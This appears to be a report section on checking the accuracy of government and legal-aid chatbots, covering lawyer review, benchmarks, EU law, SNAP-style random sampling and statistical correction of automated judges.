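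Sixteen questions also say much less about overall accuracy. Suppose AVA got one in ten of the public's questions wrong, and the test questions were typical of them:

- Chance of answering all 16 correctly: 0.9^16 = 19%
- Chance of answering all 91 correctly: 0.9^91 = less than 0.01%

Even the long list could not have established 100% accuracy, because a chatbot that gets one question in a hundred wrong would still answer every question on it correctly 40% of the time. The real test was harder than this calculation assumes because the team deliberately kept some hard questions, but easier because LawDroid had already tuned AVA on the same questions or similar ones.

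The court expected the project to take three months, but by January 2026 it had taken more than 15. In February 2025, about 11 months before the release, Runyon had described AVA as in its final testing phase. The team included two or three staff attorneys, and Runyon reports that a first project of this kind often takes about 30% of each member's time. At that rate, two attorneys would have spent the equivalent of nine months of full-time work between them over 15 months. The model costs little to run. Tom Martin, LawDroid's founder, told NBC News that 20 questions cost about 11 cents under one setup.

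Marz also lowered the project's aim. She had wanted AVA to listen to someone's situation and explain what applies to it, as the court's human facilitators do. She no longer trusted a chatbot with that because some of AVA's answers were still inaccurate or incomplete. AVA explains procedures and points people to forms, but the court says AVA cannot tell them what to do in their own case. It can still ask for missing facts, such as the type of probate and the value of the estate when someone asks whether they need to go to court.

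Martin expects to check AVA regularly after launch, though he gave no schedule, and to change its instructions or model as developers release new models and retire old ones. When the law changes, staff must first correct the court's web pages and the vetted answers, then make sure that AVA uses the new versions.

The court keeps transcripts of the conversations. *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the Alaska Court System's page of answers for users, says that the court may review them and that an outside organization may audit AVA's answers and publish a report. Such an audit would be better evidence than New York's self-grading, but the court hasn't committed to reading any of the transcripts. Although the court worked toward perfect accuracy for more than a year, the same page warns that AVA may make mistakes and tells users, who may be grieving relatives, to double-check every answer against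 the linked pages.

### How three lawyers graded Beagle+

The People's Law School launched its chatbot, Beagle+, in February 2024 to help people in British Columbia with everyday legal problems. It answers from pages on the school's websites, which volunteer lawyers review for legal accuracy, according to People's Law School's *Beagle+*. It picks up changes to the pages every night, so when staff update a page after a change in the law, the chatbot can use the new text the next day.

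People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) describes how the school tested Beagle+ before launch. Staff chose 42 difficult questions that real people had asked. The answers to 17 of them were not on the school's websites, so these questions tested whether the chatbot would say it had nothing relevant or make something up. For each question, staff wrote an ideal response and listed the points it should include.

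Three lawyers then gave every response two grades. For safety, they marked it safe, unsafe or very unsafe, depending on whether it was legally accurate on points that affect someone's rights or next steps. A minor slip, such as the wrong name for an agency, did not make a response unsafe. For value, they judged its tone, its language and how well it helped the person take a next step. The school tested seven versions in the fall of 2023:

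| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Very unsafe | Very valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, first and second instructions (same scores) | 35 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, first instructions | 37 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, second instructions | 41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, second instructions, less randomness | 39 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4, third instructions | 40 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-4-turbo, third instructions | 41 | 0 | 1 | 25 |

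The stronger models gave fewer unsafe answers, but with 42 questions a difference of one or two answers could easily be due to chance. The school also sometimes changed several things at once. Between the first and second GPT-4 versions, it rewrote the instructions and replaced whole web pages with shorter passages, so the scores can't show which change helped.

Grading value separately is useful because a safe response can still be little help. With the second instructions, the lawyers rated 41 of GPT-4's 42 responses safe but only one very valuable. A weakness of this scheme is that lawyers might grade the same omission differently. If a reply tells Dana about the £800 limit but leaves out the 14-day deadline, one lawyer might call it unsafe because the deadline affects what she must do next, while another might call it safe and give it a lower grade for value.

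According to People's Law School's *Beagle+ fetches access to justice* (2025), the chatbot was 70% accurate in April 2023, 80% in October and 90% in December. The school held it back each time and launched it at 99%. That figure can't be a score on the 42 questions, because one unsafe response would give 97.6% and none would give 100%. The school hasn't explained what it was a percentage of. GOV.UK Chat went public at about 90%, but GDS marks more strictly, so the two launch figures aren't comparable.

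### Reading every conversation

After the launch, the school's lawyers read every conversation. In February 2025, they reported that 99% had been legally accurate. More than 6,000 people used Beagle+ in 2024, so if each had one conversation, about 60 conversations were inaccurate.

The school says it dealt with every one. The web pages caused about half, so staff changed or added to the text and asked the chatbot the same questions again. For the rest, they changed the chatbot's standing instructions. For example, Beagle+ now asks which level of court a case is in when the person hasn't made that clear.

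Lawyers who read everything find questions that nobody thought to put on a test list. They can also correct false beliefs that users and the chatbot share. During development, Beagle+ reinforced the common but mistaken belief that private car sales are always final, according to Cyberjustice Laboratory. A user who already believed it would have had no reason to complain. In New York, an official reviewing the answer about tips might have accepted it because it cited a real city page. A consumer lawyer would be much more likely to catch the answer about car sales.

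However, the lawyers read the answers too late to help the people who asked, and the school doesn't mention contacting the roughly 60 people who had already received a faulty answer. A good reply on the second attempt is also weak evidence that the problem is fixed, because the chatbot may answer differently the next time.

The 99% is the school's own figure, and lawyers can miss errors. A reviewer who finds only one faulty conversation in a hundred may start to skim. The lawyers also work for the organization that writes the web pages, so they may share any misunderstandings in those pages. A second lawyer from outside the school could test the figure by regrading a few hundred conversations without seeing the first grades.

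Even so, the school has much better evidence of care than Air Canada gave the tribunal that decided *Moffatt* in the same province. If someone sued over a wrong answer, the school could produce its test results, its grading rules and a record of each fix. That evidence might defeat a claim of carelessness, but it would not compensate the user.

### How many conversations can a lawyer read?

The school hasn't published how long a review takes. Five minutes per conversation is a reasonable guess for reading a few exchanges, checking a rule and recording two grades. At that pace, someone who works 1,600 hours a year could read about 19,000 conversations, or 370 a week. The table applies the same guess to other chatbots at the rates they have reported, counting each question as a separate item where the operator gave only questions:

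| Chatbot | Items a year | Hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle+ in 2024 | 6,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Beagle+ in 2025 | 9,000 | 750 | 0.5 |
| New York's MyCity, at its summer 2025 rate | 13,000 | 1,100 | 0.7 |
| GOV.UK Chat, at its rate before the announcement | 111,000 | 9,300 | 6 |
| Canada's generative tax chatbot, at its 2025 test rate | 3.6 million | 300,000 | 188 |

A reviewer who needed ten minutes per conversation would take twice as long, and one who skimmed obvious answers might take a third of the time. AVA covers one kind of court case in one state, so its traffic may well be light enough to read in full. At five minutes each, fifty conversations a week would take about four hours.

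A charity soon reaches the limit of what its staff can review. Beagle+ costs less than $200 a month to run, so its reviewers' time is probably a much larger expense. Citizen Portal's *Legal-tech panel lays out practical testing methods for AI* (2026) is an AI-written summary of a January 2026 talk by Drew Jackson, who leads the school's digital work. According to the summary, Jackson said Beagle+ had handled more than 15,000 conversations and that the equivalent of about 0.4 of a full-time employee reviewed the flagged ones. At five minutes per conversation, that much staff time would cover about 7,700 a year, enough to review every conversation in 2024 but not in 2025.

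A national agency would need a large staff to review every chatbot conversation, though some agencies already pay for large review staffs. The Canada Revenue Agency spent about 130,000 hours in a year reviewing recorded phone calls. At five minutes per question, reviewers could check 1.56 million chatbot questions in that time, roughly as many as the test version of the agency's chatbot received in five months. At the same rate, the IRS would need about 1,300 full-time reviewers for its 25 million sessions in one filing season. No agency is likely to hire that many lawyers to read conversations when most of them are fine.

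The People's Law School began to move away from full review while its lawyers could still read every conversation. The school's *Beagle+ is generating attention* (2025) reports that lawyers had read every conversation up to August 2025, and that the school was testing an automated judge so that it could rely less on lawyers. By January 2026, the judge was scoring conversations and flagging some for staff, who could confirm or overrule its grades, so a lawyer may now never see a false answer that the judge passes.

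The school can measure that risk unusually well because lawyers have already read all the 2024 conversations and found about 60 faulty ones. It could run the judge on the same conversations and count how many of the faulty ones the judge flags. If the judge flagged 45, it would be missing about a quarter of them.

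## General-purpose chatbots: answers about public services with no public operator

Lawyers at the People's Law School could read every conversation with Beagle+ because the school ran it. If Dana asks ChatGPT whether she can take the extra shift, the agency that pays her grant never sees the question or the answer. OpenAI both develops and operates ChatGPT, which it offers for questions about almost anything. About a quarter of American adults use a chatbot every day, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026).

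### Eleven models and the British government's website

In February 2026 the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British nonprofit, published a test of how well AI models answer questions about public services. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,781 pages from GOV.UK, which an AI model turned into 22,066 question-and-answer pairs. The model imitated the style of posts on forums such as Reddit and wrote each question for an imaginary person of a certain age, income and education. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, so most of the reference answers are AI summaries of official text that no person has confirmed.

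Seven models answered 7,355 of the questions, and four ChatGPT models answered 500. None of them could search the web. Software split each reply into separate claims, and a small language model judged whether the reference answer supported each claim. Suppose a reference answer contains 10 facts and a chatbot's reply makes 20 claims, of which 15 have support:

- Precision: 15 / 20 = 75%
- Recall: 15 / 10, capped at 100%
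- Score (the harmonic mean of the two): 2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1) = 86%

A score of 86% can therefore mean that a quarter of the claims had no support, though some of those may be true facts that the reference answer omits. The recall figure can also be too high because it counts supported claims rather than the reference facts they cover. An answer with 15 supported claims about Dana's earnings limit could get full recall without mentioning the 14-day deadline. The team found that the software rarely produced overlapping claims, which should limit this problem.

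| Model | Mean score | Median score | Claims beyond the number in the reference | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 92.3% | 16.6 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 92.3% | 6.7 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 92.3% | 8.4 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 82.9% | 92.3% | 6.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 89.7% | 5.4 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 81.0% | 95.6% | 14.2 | 0.2% |
| ChatGPT o3 | 81.0% | 96.0% | 14.0 | 0.2% |
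| GPT-OSS 20B | 79.7% | 93.3% | 11.8 | 0.2% |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 78.7% | 93.8% | 7.5 | 0.6% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 78.6% | 92.7% | 8.5 | 0.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 74.5% | 85.7% | 5.7 | 1.4% |

The gap between the mean and the median matters more than the ranking. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's replies scored about 96% or better, but enough scored badly to pull its mean down to 81%. Someone who has had several good answers can't tell when the next one will be bad. The ranking is shaky because testing 500 questions leaves a margin of error of almost three points, and because Llama 3.1 8B also judged the replies.

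The models hardly ever refused to answer. Even the highest refusal rate, 1.4%, is close to the error rate of the detector, which misclassified about one valid answer in 150 as a refusal. GOV.UK Chat, by comparison, leaves about 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. All of the questions from the Open Data Institute (ODI) had an answer on GOV.UK, so a model that could answer correctly had no reason to refuse. But models also answered when they could not do so correctly. The ODI argues that "no advice is better than bad advice" for questions like these.

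One of its examples supports that view. Guardian's Allowance is a British payment for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. GPT-OSS 20B's answer wrongly stated that a carer could get it only as the guardian of a child who had died, and that other benefits for the child would rule it out. A grandmother who believed this would not claim, but she might have looked elsewhere if she had been given no answer. Llama 3.1 8B's answer wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate required a court order, which could have cost a parent unnecessary legal fees. Qwen3 32B gave a small charity a tax deadline without asking about its legal form, on which the deadline depends.

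All the errors the Open Data Institute (ODI) described came from small models that anyone can download. Few people use these directly, but a council with little money might build a chatbot on one, and the ODI suggests that small models often suit the public sector better.

### Newer models, on American food benefits

Developers have since released Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the GPT-6 models. The ODI's published scores don't cover these, but Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) does, using questions about SNAP, the US food benefit. For each question, policy experts approved a list of points that a reliable answer should cover, with about seven points on average. As of October 12, the best model, Claude Opus 5, covered 77% of them. The version of Claude Haiku that the ODI had tested covered 54%, and its successor 63%. These scores measure the share of points covered, not the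 share of answers that are correct, so a reply can cover six points out of seven and still omit the one that someone needs to keep their benefit. Opus 5 also took about half an hour of working time per question, which few people would wait for.

In June, the models Vals AI tested averaged 28% with one reply and no web search. Adding only web search raised the average to 33%, adding only a longer conversation raised it to 53%, and adding both raised it to 58%. Vals AI concludes that chatbots do better when they ask questions as a caseworker would.

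That would help Dana, but the sample conversation Vals AI published does not quite show it. The chatbot asked the client nothing in its first reply. The follow-up questions came from the client, which was another AI model whose instructions already listed what a good answer should mention. Dana can't ask about a rule she has never heard of. The Oxford medical trial had a similar problem. Its simulated patients got much better results than real people did.

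### Voting rules in English and Spanish

Chatbots' answers about voting are a useful comparison because developers have had strong reasons to get them right. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies disinformation, tested the free default versions of six models with web search on. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote 20 questions for each of ten US states and asked each model every question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 responses. Fifteen questions per state were ones any voter might ask, such as whether someone else may return their ballot. The other five contained false or disputed claims.

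The researchers first compiled full answers from official sources. An AI model flagged possible faults in the replies to the ordinary questions, and seven analysts then graded those replies. They marked a reply as incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
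|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

(The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude are calculated from the drops and thresholds in the report.)

Overall, 71% of English replies to the ordinary questions were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or false. In Spanish, the figures were 55% and 18%. Omissions caused most of the difference, even though the Spanish replies were about as long as the English ones or longer. When asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, the models gave a full and correct answer 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. A Spanish speaker may not notice what is missing, because the answer is fluent, its main point is correct, and there is nothing to compare it with.

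An earlier test by two news organizations also found this gap, with errors in more than half of the Spanish answers about elections and 43% of the English ones (Fortune, 2024). The tests used different models and methods, so these figures can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

A voter might not get an important detail without knowing to ask for it. Utah requires voters to write four digits of an ID number on a mail ballot, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 replies mentioned the signature check. Of 36 replies to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those explained the signature check.

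The models did much better on the loaded questions, refuting the false claim in 91% of English replies and 89% of Spanish ones. Journalists had already written a great deal about most of these claims, but they write much less about carers' grants.

ISD chose states with recent or disputed rule changes, so the results are probably worse than those of a national test would have been. It asked each question once and reached five of the models through the developers' programming interfaces, not the apps voters use. Its staff tested Meta's chatbot by hand, so that score isn't strictly comparable with the others.

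### Who could check answers that no agency gives?

Only the developer can change the model, and ISD's results suggest that developers could do much more. In Ohio, the best model gave accurate and complete answers 83% of the time and the worst did so 30% of the time, although the state's official pages were available to all of them. ISD attributes this gap to differences between the models.

Developers can also act quickly. Around February 2, 2026, Google's AI search began replacing written answers with lists of links, more often for election questions than for others, according to States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT would show voting information compiled by the nonprofit Democracy Works starting in fall 2026, after ISD's June test.

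The main objection is that a developer can't keep up with every public office's rules. If developers had to guarantee every answer, they would probably do what Google did and stop writing answers on difficult subjects. Dana would then get a list of links, which is safer than a false yes but leaves her to work out the rules herself.

This is a good argument against requiring perfection, but a weaker one against requiring checks. A developer can see which benefits people ask about most, have experts write reference answers for those, and publish the chatbot's scores by subject and language. It can also train the model to flag answers that may be wrong. Majithia and colleagues suspect that companies avoid this because a chatbot that does so may look worse than its competitors. Elections got a partnership because they are prominent, but smaller benefits may never get one without a legal duty.

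Public bodies know the rules first and write the pages that chatbots read. Government sites supplied 60% of the citations in replies to ISD's ordinary questions. In Arizona, no model scored above 70%, and even GPT-5.5 had its worst result there. Five of the six models gave an old deadline for voters to fix a signature that officials could not match, five business days after the election instead of the five calendar days allowed in 2026. The election was on Tuesday, November 3, so a voter who trusted the chatbot might have turned up on November 10, two days too late. ISD suspects that current information is hard to find when nearly every model makes the same mistake.

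In a more extreme case from Vals AI's sample conversation, someone in Missouri asked how long unused food benefits would stay on their card after they stopped qualifying. A state can remove benefits nine months after issuing them or after nine months without card use, and Missouri uses the first rule. The chatbot replied that the state's website did not give the rule and that its policy memos were behind a password, problems no developer can fix. Vals AI recommends that states publish more of their procedures, along with a file called llms.txt that lists the pages an AI model should treat as authoritative. Maryland, one of two states or territories with such a file, also uses it to ask models not to paraphrase emergency alerts.

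An agency cannot make a chatbot read its pages, and chatbots can ignore an llms.txt file. Models made the mistakes the ODI found even though GOV.UK is one of the best-organized government websites in the world. In 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that Pennsylvania could not reject a mail ballot just because the voter had left the date off the envelope or got it wrong. The ruling was widely available by June 2026, yet every model gave the old rule in at least one language. Vals AI argues that the bottleneck is data, not the models, but the top score on its own leaderboard rose from 68% to 77% in four months as new models came out, which casts doubt on this.

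Agencies could at least check the answers chatbots give people. ISD recommends that election officials regularly ask chatbots the questions voters are likely to ask and report errors to the developers. The most expensive model in ISD's test cost 17.5 cents per response, so asking six models 300 questions each would cost at most $315, plus the time of someone who knows the rules. The agency would still depend on the developers to act on its reports.

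That leaves Dana to check the answer herself. She chose a general-purpose chatbot over the official site, and no public body has promised her that the answer is right. Only she and the developer can see the conversation, and she knows her own circumstances. She can also check the answer by asking a second chatbot, which takes a minute.

However, people seldom open the sources, and asking a second chatbot would not have helped with the Arizona deadline, because five of the six were wrong. States United Democracy Center (2026) studied nearly 1,000 responses and found that chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. It is reasonable to expect Dana to mention all her work if a chatbot asks, but not to detect a rule that the chatbot left out.

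ISD's results suggest that developers should test for mistakes and correct them, while public bodies should publish current rules and report errors. If neither does, readers have to check the chatbot's answers themselves.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements, including risk management and human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. One high-risk category covers AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits. ChatGPT is not doing any of this for an authority when it answers Dana, so it falls outside that category no matter how much she loses.

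A public agency's own chatbot is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples for the high-risk category that covers evaluating eligibility for public services. A chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about a particular person's claim is high-risk, because the answers influence the decision. A system that matches people with suitable services and fills in their applications is not, because it doesn't evaluate eligibility. None of the examples for this category concerns a chatbot that answers the public.

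The closest comparison is in the draft's discussion of credit, where a tool that tells loan applicants how their answers may affect their chance of approval is not high-risk as long as it plays no part in the lender's assessment. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that tells Dana she can take the shift would probably not be high-risk, because the draft treats evaluation as a step in the authority's own process. One could still argue that the chatbot evaluates her eligibility if she types in her earnings and it replies that she still qualifies.

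Oddly, the strict rules apply to a chatbot whose answers go to a trained official, but probably not to one whose answers go straight to Dana. The Act protects people from decisions that authorities make with AI, but not from their own decisions based on a chatbot's answers.

Even the final guidelines will not be binding (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, 2026). A law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the strict rules for systems in this category to December 2, 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). For systems already in use by then, public authorities have until August 2030 to comply (McCann FitzGerald, *Essential Services Spotlight*, 2026).

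The transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026, as the law firm Cobalt notes. They require chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. A provider can meet this requirement even if its chatbot gives Dana the wrong earnings limit.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, will not fill the gap. It counts software as a product and requires manufacturers to compensate people for death, injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defective product, even if nobody was careless. But people cannot claim for financial loss alone, so the directive would not help a carer who has to repay three months of grant or a taxpayer who faces a penalty.

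She could still sue under national law for a careless statement or a broken contract. Air Canada lost such a case, but it had offered its chatbot as a guide to its own fares. The Munich order over Google's search summary did not involve a misled reader. A reader who sued the developer of a general-purpose chatbot would probably have to show that it was reasonable to rely on its answer about a public benefit, even though the developer does not run the benefit and warns users that its chatbot makes mistakes.

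## How an operator can keep checking after launch

Once a chatbot becomes popular, its operator can't read every answer. Agencies that pay benefits face a similar problem with their decisions. SNAP, the US food-benefit program, deals with it by checking a random sample of cases throughout the year. Both the system and the ways states have manipulated it are well documented.

### How states check food benefits

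State agencies decide who gets SNAP and how much, and so far the federal government has paid for all the benefits. Each month, every state draws a random sample of households that received them. State reviewers go through each household's file, interview the household again, confirm its circumstances from other sources and work out the correct benefit. States review about 50,000 cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then re-reviews about half of them, according to its *SNAP Quality Control*. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) put that share at about a third in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*.

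The federal rule *§ 275.11 Sampling*, published in the eCFR, requires a large state to review at least 2,400 cases a year, or 1,020 if it agrees not to blame a bad result on the sample size. Staff may not swap a chosen household for another. A separate sample covers people whose benefits the state denied or stopped.

The department compares its findings with the state's and uses the differences to adjust the result for the state's whole sample. This produces the payment error rate, the total of overpayments and underpayments divided by all the benefits paid. Errors of $58 a month or less currently don't count. When reviewers find an error, the state must correct it for that household by paying what it owes or recovering what it overpaid.

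The department publishes the rates each June. The national rate for the 2025 fiscal year was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, according to USDA (2026). A state with a rate of 6% or above must submit a plan to address the causes. From October 2027, most of these states will also have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of their residents' benefits. For California, 15% would come to about $1.9 billion a year.

### What happens when money depends on the score

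States had already found ways to improve their scores without improving their decisions. The department paid bonuses to states with low or falling error rates until Congress ended them in 2018, according to FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group. USDA Office of Inspector General's *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (2015), an audit of eight states, found that consultants and review committees had helped states remove errors from the results. When reviewers found an error, they looked for something to offset it. One household had received too much because it had underreported its income, so the reviewer helped it identify prescription costs it had never claimed. In seven of the states, the error rate fell by an average of 55% between the year before the state hired a consultant and the year after. The auditors attributed the drop mainly to the consultants, but the department objected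 that the auditors had not documented other possible causes.

According to the Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, Virginia admitted that its consultant had trained reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct and, if they couldn't, to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. When reviewers objected, their manager intimidated them into going along. The Department of Justice says five state agencies eventually settled similar claims. Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA* reports that the consultants in Wisconsin got paid only if the state won a bonus. The USDA stopped publishing SNAP error rates for two years while it examined every state's system (USDA, 2018).

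The federal re-review had not prevented any of this. Under eCFR's *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring*, federal reviewers work from the household's file and the state's review records, although they may also interview people. A case the state had tidied up would probably look correct to them too.

A chatbot's operator could inflate its score in the same way without anyone lying. Suppose staff grade 1,000 answers and mark 100 wrong, and a manager asks for a second opinion on those 100. If the second reader overturns 30, the score rises from 90% to 93%. All 30 changes may be justified, but nobody rechecked the 900 answers marked right. Leaving out awkward answers, as New York did with those marked "Room for Improvement", has the same effect as dropping cases from the sample.

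The payment error rate also doesn't count wrongful refusals, since a family that a state wrongly turns away receives no payment. CBPP (2026), a research group that supports the program, reports that some states have reduced errors partly by making it harder for eligible families to get benefits. Corinth (2026), however, shows in *Paying for Payment Errors* that adding a household lowers the state's rate if the likely error, as a share of that household's benefit, is below the current rate. States therefore have an incentive to enroll people with simple, well-documented circumstances and to avoid enrolling people whose circumstances are hard to verify. Corinth found that caseloads had not fallen further in the states with the strongest incentive to cut errors, though the new rules may have reduced caseloads everywhere.

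An accuracy score creates the same temptation, because a chatbot that is right 90% of the time overall would score higher if it refused a kind of question that it gets right 85% of the time. SNAP has a separate error rate for denials and terminations, which USDA put at 44.5% in 2023. That rate includes late and unclear notices, so it is not the share of people wrongly refused, and the states' new payments do not depend on it. An operator that sets a target for accuracy should also set one for the share of questions answered, and have someone read a sample of the refusals.

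### What a chatbot's operator can copy

Random selection, a ban on substitutions, a second review by outsiders and weighting errors by their size would all work for a chatbot. APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), a guide from an association of state agencies, points out that the payment error rate counts dollars, so a few large mistakes can outweigh many small ones. A chatbot's accuracy score usually counts a wrong phone number and a wrong earnings limit equally. Graders can't put an exact dollar value on a wrong answer, but they can at least keep a separate count of errors that could make someone lose money or a legal right.

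The interview is harder to copy, because the logs don't include facts like Dana's second job, which a SNAP reviewer could learn about by asking. If users sign in, the operator could invite a few dozen of them each month to a short call, in which a caseworker asks about facts missing from the chat.

The SNAP timetable is also too slow. The rates for the year that ended in September 2025 came out the following June, and by then a chatbot could be running on a different model.

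### How many answers to read

Suppose an operator believes that its chatbot is about 90% accurate and wants to know the true figure to within two percentage points. At the usual 95% confidence, meaning that the method gives a range containing the true figure 95 times out of 100, the number of answers to grade is:

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² = 865

An operator with 20,000 answers a year needs almost as many grades as one with 20 million, provided that it chooses the answers at random. Smaller samples leave much more room for luck:

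| Graded answers | Found correct | Plausible true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4% to 78% |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% |
| 300 | 270 | 86% to 93% |
| 865 | 779 | 88% to 92% |

The first row shows the result Canada's auditors got from Charlie. That result could have come from a chatbot that is nearly always wrong or from one that is usually right.

Finding no errors can also be misleading. If 1% of a chatbot's answers contain a serious error, the chance of seeing none in 300 random answers is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Finding none in a sample that size therefore does little to rule out error rates below 1%. At GOV.UK Chat's rate of use before its announcement, a 1% error rate would mean about 1,100 serious errors a year. To rule out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 answers without finding a serious error.

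An overall sample gives only a rough estimate of a chatbot's accuracy on any single subject. If 5% of questions are about carers' grants, a random sample of 865 answers will include about 43 on that subject, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. A subject on which mistakes are serious needs its own sample of 865 answers. To calculate overall accuracy, the operator must then weight each subject's result by its share of questions. For example, if the chatbot is right 80% of the time on carers' grants and 91% on everything else, its overall accuracy is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 91%, or about 90%. A simple average of the two scores would give 85.5%.

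The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendation* (2022) compares ways to choose which agency decisions in individual cases to review for quality, and the choices are the same for a chatbot's answers. Reading everything suits small caseloads, as it suited the lawyers who checked Beagle+. Random sampling works for large caseloads, but reviewers spend time on cases with nothing wrong. Sampling some subjects more heavily focuses their time on known risks but may miss other kinds of problems. Selecting cases with particular features helps reviewers study a known problem but may hide unknown ones. The recommendation advises agencies to consider combining methods. An operator needs at least a random sample to measure how common errors are and a targeted search to find more of them.

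A rule based on the score should not require more precision than the sample provides. The error-rate thresholds for SNAP's new charges are two percentage points apart, but the 95% range around a typical state's error rate is 4.4 points wide. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that if Montana's true rate had equaled its 2023 estimate, the state would have had a 52% chance of owing 5% of benefits and a 48% chance of owing nothing, depending on which cases were sampled. The program's older penalties allow for this by using the lower end of the range, which gives the state the benefit of the doubt. An operator deciding whether a chatbot should keep answering questions about a risky subject should instead give users the benefit of the doubt, and act if the chatbot might plausibly be below the required standard, without waiting until that is almost certain.

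### Correcting an automated judge

An automated judge can read every answer, but it makes two kinds of mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. An operator that knows both can work back from the share of answers flagged to the share that are wrong:

true error rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

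Suppose the judge flags 12% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95:

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3%

Out of 1,000 answers, about 93 are wrong. The judge flags about 75 of those and misses the rest. It also flags 45 of the 907 right answers, for a total of 120 flags.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which statisticians first worked out for imperfect screening tests. The paper counts correct answers instead of errors, but the algebra is the same. To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, experts grade a random set of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the operator compares the two. If the experts find 50 wrong answers and the judge had flagged 40 of them, its sensitivity is about 0.80.

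The uncertainty in that comparison carries over to the corrected figure. Suppose the judge in the example reads 10,000 answers, and experts grade 500 of them and find about 47 wrong. The corrected error rate then has a margin of about 2.9 percentage points either way. If the operator ignored the judge and used only the experts' 500 grades, the margin would be about 2.5 points. On a benchmark where people vote for the better of two answers, Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to beat human grading alone. But if the judge in the example wrongly flagged only 2% of right answers instead of 5%, using it would give a more precise estimate than the experts' grades alone.

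An operator whose chatbot is right about nine times out of ten may measure its error rate more precisely with human reviewers than with a middling judge. The judge is still useful for finding individual errors. It flags 120 of every 1,000 answers, and these include most of the wrong ones. More than 60% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 9% of a random sample.

The operator also has to remeasure the judge periodically, because its sensitivity and specificity depend on what it is grading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) adds the two figures and subtracts one, so a judge that does no better than chance scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On a set of biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 when it graded one model's answers and 0.38 when it graded another's. In the worst case, using a single correction for both models led to the wrong conclusion,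 with high confidence, that the more accurate model was worse.

This could easily happen when an operator updates its chatbot. Suppose the new model makes as many mistakes as the old one, but subtler ones, so the judge's sensitivity drops from 0.80 to 0.60. The judge will flag 10.1% of answers instead of 12%, and the old correction will turn that into an error rate of 6.8%. The operator would announce that errors had fallen by more than a quarter when the true rate hadn't changed. Having people grade a few hundred new answers after each change of model would reveal the problem. The operator also needs new human grades after changing the judge.

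### Keeping reviewers alert

Human graders also miss things, and they miss a larger share when there is little to find. In a 2005 experiment led by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who almost never find anything learn that "nothing here" is nearly always right, so they stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find.

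Airports have the same problem, because hardly any bags contain a weapon. Many X-ray machines can project a picture of a fake weapon onto the image of a real bag. The screener finds out at once whether they caught it, and supervisors get a record of each screener's detection rate. In later laboratory work, Wolfe's team found that short bursts of frequent targets, with immediate feedback, helped people catch rare ones afterward. It is less clear how much the fake weapons help screeners catch real ones, because real ones are too rare to provide good statistics. Screeners may also learn to recognize the fakes.

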